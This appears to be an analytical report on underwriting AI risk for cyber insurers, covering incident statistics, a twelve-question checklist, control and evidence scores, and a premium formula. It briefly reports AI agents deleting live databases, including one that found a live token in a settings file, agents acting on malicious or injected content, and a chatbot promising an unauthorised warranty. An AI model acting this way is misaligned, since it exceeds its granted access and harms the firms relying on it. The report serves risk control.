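Erin Kenneally, who runs a company called DLTASKOP, argues that the questions insurers already ask are mostly the wrong ones for AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that Kenneally coded 357 public AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cyber control would have interrupted or substantially reduced the harm in each. No such control applied in 329 cases (92%). In the other 28, existing controls would have helped but not completely prevented the incident.

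The 92% depends heavily on which incidents become public. Kenneally used sources such as the AI Incident Database. As RAND's count showed, most public incidents involving generative AI concern misinformation and deepfakes. Multi-factor authentication at the example firm can't prevent a faked video of a politician, but the firm would have no insurance claim to make for the video. Deployers' own losses, such as a bill run up with a stolen key that a spending cap would have limited, rarely become public. The share of a typical deployer's AI losses that ordinary controls could reduce is probably well above 8%, but nobody has measured it.

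Kenneally also has a commercial interest in the result, because DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. *Artificial Insurance*, an earlier position paper by Kenneally, had already argued that policies, controls and measurements fit AI risk badly across 15 categories. The coding may still be right, but the figure depends on many judgments about what a control would have done, and a second group of coders should check them.

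The reasoning behind the figure is more convincing than the figure itself. Hinton quotes Kenneally as saying that multi-factor authentication and similar controls can't establish whether an AI decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority". The risk-modelling company CyberCube also points out that AI can cause harm when it works exactly as designed and nobody attacks it, as happened with the chatbot that promised customers too generous a warranty.

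Older controls still matter against attacks. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the UK cyber agency's data began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. This is consistent with Kenneally's 92%, which describes public AI incidents rather than cyber incidents. An insurer should therefore keep its existing questions and add some about AI.

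### Twelve questions

Leung and colleagues argue that underwriters can reasonably ask for engineering records, such as an agent's permissions and the design of its backups. The checklist below asks for such records on each subject. In the last column, "proposed here" marks anything that does not come from the sources above.

| | Question | Acceptable evidence | Loss addressed | What a good answer leaves open | Basis |
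|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which models and agents does the firm use, who owns each, and what can it reach? | A dated list, checked against sign-on logs and expense claims | Leaks through unapproved tools, damage by unsupervised agents | Use on private phones | QBE, Trout and colleagues; the check is proposed here |
| 2 | Which AI services can staff open without single sign-on and a second factor? | The identity provider's list of services, with exceptions | Misuse of a stolen staff account | Stolen browser sessions and API keys | Proposed here, adapting At-Bay's question on email |
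| 3 | Does each application have its own key and a hard spending cap, and how much could a thief spend in a day? | The provider's list of keys and caps | LLMjacking | Charges up to the cap | QBE; the daily figure is proposed here |
| 4 | Does the search program check the user's permissions before text enters the prompt? | A test in which an ordinary employee asks for a restricted file | Leaks inside the firm | Folders that too many people can already open | Proposed here |
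| 5 | Which agents can delete live data, pay money or send data outside the firm? | Each agent's permissions, and the log of a test action that the system refused | Deleted data, wrong payments, leaks | Harm within the permissions | Leung and colleagues; the test is proposed here |
| 6 | Which actions need a second person's approval, and can the agent act without it? | The approval log, with the share of requests refused | Actions that are hard to undo | Approvers who miss a dangerous request | Leung and colleagues, Trout and colleagues |
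| 7 | Could any credential within an agent's reach also delete the backups? | The backup account's settings, and the date and length of the last test restore | A deleted database | Changes since the last backup | Leung and colleagues; the restore record is proposed here |
| 8 | Which AI systems does the firm log, and what does each log leave out? | Full records of runs that the underwriter picks | Claims the firm can't prove | The harm itself, which a log doesn't prevent | QBE, Leung and colleagues; the underwriter's choice is proposed here |
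| 9 | Which records does only a vendor hold, and must the vendor hand them over? | The contract clause and a test export | Claims that depend on the vendor's records | Records the vendor deletes before the firm asks | Leung and colleagues; the test export is proposed here |
| 10 | When did the firm last test its alerts with a planted event, and who responded? | The log of the test | Thefts and leaks that go on for hours | Attacks unlike the test | QBE for alerts; the test is proposed here |
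| 11 | In the last five drills, how long did the agent keep working after the planted event? | The logs of all five | Harm that continues until somebody stops the agent | Damage done in seconds | QBE for quick revocation; the measurement is proposed here |
| 12 | Does the response plan cover harm without an intruder, and when did staff last rehearse it? | The plan and notes from the exercise | Delay after an agent's mistake | Whether the policy covers the loss | Trout and colleagues for the plan; the rest is proposed here |

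An insurer with room for only three questions should choose those on spending caps, agents' permissions and backups. Each of these controls limits a loss even if nobody notices the problem for hours. The checklist's twelve questions do little to address wrong answers, so a firm whose chatbot advises customers should also say what it allows the chatbot to promise and how it checks the answers.

Some survey evidence supports the question on owners. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 501 American IT and security leaders, 77% of whom reported that an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year. Security teams led agent approval at only 6% of the firms that used agents. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, paid for the survey, and the survey defined incidents broadly. But 57% reported a confirmed case, so the broad definition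 doesn't fully explain the 77% figure.

*Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports an ISACA survey of more than 1,800 security professionals, in which only 8% said their organisation regularly held exercises for AI incidents and 64% said it had never held one. An insurer that refused every applicant that hadn't held an exercise would have few customers, so it could instead make cover conditional on holding one within, say, 90 days.

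### Questions about scope and exceptions

"Do you log all AI use?" is a bad question, because almost no firm can truthfully answer yes. The example firm logs its document assistant and its coding agent, but it can't log AI use on an employee's private phone. A manager who thinks only of the official systems might tick "yes" anyway. At-Bay's form includes a similarly absolute question about multi-factor authentication on "all email access", and any misrepresentation in the answers is grounds for rescinding the policy. The manufacturer in the Travelers case lost its cover this way.

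An insurer could replace the question about logging with four others:

- Which AI systems does the firm log, and which ones does it know it doesn't log?
- Does each log contain the prompt, the response, the full tool calls and the credential that the agent used?
- How long does the firm keep the text, and how long the metadata?
- When did somebody last retrieve a complete record, and was anything missing?

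Suppose the firm answers that it logs the document assistant and the coding agent in full, lists its retention periods, and says it gets chat records from the provider's export. It also discloses that it doesn't log two old scripts, which still use a key that bypasses the gateway. The underwriter can then give the firm 30 days to move the scripts to the gateway. The disclosure also protects the firm, because the insurer can hardly claim later that the firm hid the scripts.

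At-Bay's form already has some good examples of this kind of question. When asked about software that watches computers for signs of attack, a firm can tick "Deployed but not actively monitored", a gap that a yes-or-no question would hide. When asked whether anyone can alter the backups, it can tick "Unknown", so the underwriter knows what to ask next.

Questions that ask for numbers also help. Trout and colleagues compare asking whether a car has brakes with asking how far it travels before it stops. Similarly, an insurer that asks whether an agent has protection against prompt injection will hear "yes" from anyone who has bought a detector. It would learn more by asking how many attacks got through in a named test, provided the test resembles the agent's work.

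### A shorter list for a small firm

An accountancy practice with 12 staff might use only a chat subscription and the AI features in its office software. It has no API keys, and the vendors hold nearly all the records, so five questions should be enough:

- Which AI products do staff use, including free ones?
- Does every account require a second factor, and who closes it when somebody leaves?
- Has anyone checked for client folders that the whole office can open?
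- Has the firm switched on the vendor's audit log, and how long does the vendor keep it?
- Can any AI feature send messages, change records or pay money without a person confirming it?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the practice has an agent, whatever the vendor calls it, and the insurer should add the questions on permissions, approval and backups. A few screenshots would be enough evidence for the other questions. At two hours of work and $50 an hour, this costs the practice $100. The full list might take 30 hours, or $1,500, which would be far too much for a policy that costs $2,000 a year but is less than 4% of the example firm's $40,000 premium.

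### Scoring the coding agent

The twelve answers alone don't provide an overall judgment. Leung and colleagues propose three scores for each way a particular AI system could cause a loss, one each for the control boundary, evidence and insurance.

| Score | Control boundary | Evidence | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing technical stops the harmful action | Nobody could reconstruct what happened | No cover, an exclusion, or a condition the firm hasn't met |
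| 1 | Some controls, but incomplete or easy to bypass | Some logs, but incomplete or unconnected | The policy is silent or its wording uncertain |
| 2 | Working controls that the firm monitors and uses every day | Connected logs from all the main systems | Cover for AI losses by name, with sublimits or narrow conditions |
| 3 | Continuous checks against set criteria, which would reveal a bypass | Claim-grade evidence | Cover designed for this kind of loss |

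The control score is the lowest of the system's scores against three dangers: misuse by a legitimate user, the model's own errors, and manipulation from outside. A firm that has blocked an agent's mistakes but not hidden instructions therefore gets no credit for blocking the mistakes. The control, evidence and insurance scores stay separate, because good logs can't make up for an exclusion in the policy. Leung and colleagues give PocketOS 0 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance.

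Suppose the example firm scores the risk that its coding agent deletes live data. At first, the agent works under a developer's account that can delete the live database. It has instructions not to do so, and its log leaves out the commands it runs. The firm then makes four changes, one at a time.

| Situation | Control | Evidence | Insurance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unbounded |
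| The agent gets its own account, for the test database only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unreconstructable |
| The firm records full tool calls and connects them with the database's log | 1 | 2 | 1 | Partially bounded |
| The firm removes a live token from the developers' machines, requires a second person to approve live deletions, and monitors both controls | 2 | 2 | 1 | Controlled and retained |
| The insurer adds an endorsement that covers agents' errors up to $100,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Transfer-aligned |

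After the first change, the control score rises only to 1, because the agent could still find the live token in a settings file, as happened at PocketOS. "Controlled and retained" means the agent has working limits and good records, but the firm may well have to bear the loss itself. "Transfer-aligned" means the controls, evidence and cover are all good enough to support a claim, though the cover may still be smaller than the loss. If a deletion cost $220,000, as in the earlier example, the endorsement would leave the firm with $120,000 of the loss.

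The insurance score can also fall when the firm has changed nothing. It would drop from 2 to 0 if the insurer added an AI exclusion at renewal. Leung and colleagues record whether a firm knows that it is bearing a risk, which may be the most useful part for a finance director who believes that the cyber policy covers any loss caused by computers.

The scores are untested. Leung and colleagues chose the threshold of 2 by judgment and have not measured how often two people would give the same system the same score. Until somebody measures this, the scores are a good way to find the weakest part of an arrangement but a poor basis for comparing two applicants.

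### From answers to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the price of AI cover:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected annual loss, and the next three adjust it. The second column applies the terms to a deletion by the coding agent, and the third shows which checklist answers affect them.

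| Term | Meaning | Answers that enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The cost of one deletion | Backups, revocation time |
| Probability | The chance of a deletion per run | Agents' permissions, approval, test results |
| Exposure | The number of runs in a year | Inventory, logs |
| System | An adjustment for features that affect risk but are hard to measure | How independently the agent works, strength of its defences |
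| Sector | An adjustment for the firm's business | The ordinary form |
| Accumulation | An addition for losses that hit many customers at once | The model providers named in the inventory |

Suppose the firm has 18,250 runs a year that change live data, and one in 365,000 such runs deletes something important. The firm can expect 0.05 deletions a year, or one every 20 years. At $220,000 each, the expected loss is $11,000 a year. If the insurer adds 20% for accumulation and takes a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium for this one kind of loss is about $14,700. This assumes no adjustment for system or sector. A real price would also allow for the firm's retention and the insurer's running costs.

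Suppose the firm moves its backups out of the agent's reach. This cuts the outage from 20 hours to five and the repair bill to $40,000. With the outage costing $8,000 an hour, a deletion now costs $80,000, and the premium falls to about $5,300. If the insurer also gave a 40% discount for good backups in the system term, the premium would fall to $3,200, but the insurer would be counting the same improvement twice. The formula does not prevent this, so an insurer has to decide in advance which term each answer belongs to.

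The probability is the hardest term to estimate. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating it from tests of the agent until there is enough claims data. Tests work for common failures, such as wrong answers. But to be 95% confident that an agent deletes live data in fewer than one in 365,000 runs, a tester would need about 1.1 million runs without a deletion. For rare disasters such as this, an underwriter would do better to ask whether the agent's account can delete the data.

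Trout and colleagues report that insurers of nuclear plants vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. For language models, Trout and colleagues would give a larger discount for separating the instructions an agent follows from the data it reads than for a detector that a creative attacker can get past. This fits the test results for detectors, which vary too much to justify a fixed discount for having one.

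### Thin data, false answers and old ones

Nobody knows yet which of the twelve answers predict losses, and it will take a long time to find out. If firms with good answers had a 2.5% yearly chance of an AI claim and firms with bad answers had a 5% chance, an insurer would need about 900 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year's claims. Few insurers have that many comparable customers. They could pool their data, but only if they asked the same questions, which is a good argument for the standard forms that Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write. In the meantime, an insurer should give small discounts for most good answers and refuse cover only for faults that could cause a loss in an obvious way, such as an agent that can delete both the data and the backups.

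False answers are a more immediate problem. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at organisations with at least 2,500 employees. Of those who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA, which paid for the survey, suggests that firms may have become more confident because they invested after an incident, or that they are more confident than their controls justify.

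A third explanation is that firms that look harder find more incidents. Rosanes (2026) similarly argues in *Why a clean incident history is a poor proxy for cyber readiness* that a clean record may reflect weak monitoring. All three explanations suggest that an underwriter should not reward an applicant for feeling confident or for reporting no incidents.

A firm can also show the insurer only its best records. The underwriter can prevent this by picking the runs at random. If a fifth of the agent's runs lack a complete record, a sample of five will include at least one such run 67% of the time, and a sample of ten 89% of the time. The firm can show the records for the chosen runs on a video call and keep the files, so that the insurer doesn't build up an archive that hackers would want.

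Answers also go out of date. At-Bay's form requires applicants to report changes that happen before the policy begins. For later changes, the insurer could ask for a short update within 30 days of any of these events: a new agent that can change live data, a new model provider, or a decision to switch off a log. The list has to be short and exact, because every extra duty gives the insurer another reason to dispute a claim.

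None of the example firm's answers makes a failure at its model provider less likely. The inventory helps the insurer count how many customers depend on that provider, but some dependencies won't appear on any list. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) describes how attackers released a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, in March. It was available for only 40 minutes, but Mercor, an AI data supplier whose customers had never chosen the tool, installed it and later reported a breach.

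The same article covers external scans of 18,160 AI suppliers by Black Kite, which sells such data to insurers among others. The scans flagged a critical unpatched flaw at one in three suppliers, but Black Kite's research chief calls each flag a "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". An insurer could use the scans to decide which suppliers to ask about, but it would be unfair to raise a firm's premium because of one flag. The insurer has to rely on sublimits, reinsurance or exclusions for failures that hit hundreds of customers at once.

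### Audits and usage data

In an audit, someone other than the applicant checks the answers. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between, technical tests every few months, and a full audit every year. For firms that buy their AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* has auditors examine how the firm assesses its vendors and monitors settings, training and incident logging.

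An auditor can find a forgotten access token, which no questionnaire would reveal. But audits are expensive, and a firm can give an agent new permissions the day after the audit ends. If the applicant chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient. Audits make the most sense for firms whose agents can move money or change live data.

Insurers could instead get data directly from model providers, much as some car insurers get driving data. Trout and colleagues list what a provider could share:

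- how often the customer replaces its keys, and how often it reaches its rate limits
- whether the provider's content filters are on, and how often they block a request
- which model versions the customer uses
- which tools its agents call, in what order, and how often they take high-impact actions
- how the customer structures its system prompts
- summaries of what the model's output is about

Such data would be cheap to collect, always up to date, and give the insurer a real figure for exposure, so that a firm with one little-used chatbot needn't pay the same as a firm of equal size with a hundred agents. But the provider can't see whether the firm's backups work or whether a database accepted a request to delete a table, and it has no data on self-hosted models. If a faulty model causes a loss, the insurer may also want to sue the provider that supplied the data.

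Privacy is the most serious objection to this method. System prompts can contain trade secrets, and the order of an agent's tool calls can reveal how a business works. Summaries are not always anonymous. In the accountancy practice with 12 staff, a weekly count of topics could show that somebody had asked about divorce or debt. In the EU, the data-protection rules that limit the firm's own log would also apply to any of this data the insurer could link to a person.

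Most of the useful data contains no text from prompts or responses. The example firm could let its provider share the age of its keys, its spending caps, the model versions, the filter settings and a daily count of high-impact actions. Prompts, responses and topic summaries would stay with the firm unless it made a claim.

The firm should also get a written answer on whether the insurer may use the data to refuse a claim. For example, if a developer turned off a filter for one afternoon in March and an unrelated loss followed in June, the insurer might use the March lapse to refuse the claim. Without a term preventing this, the firm could be worse off for having shared its data than a competitor that only filled in the form.
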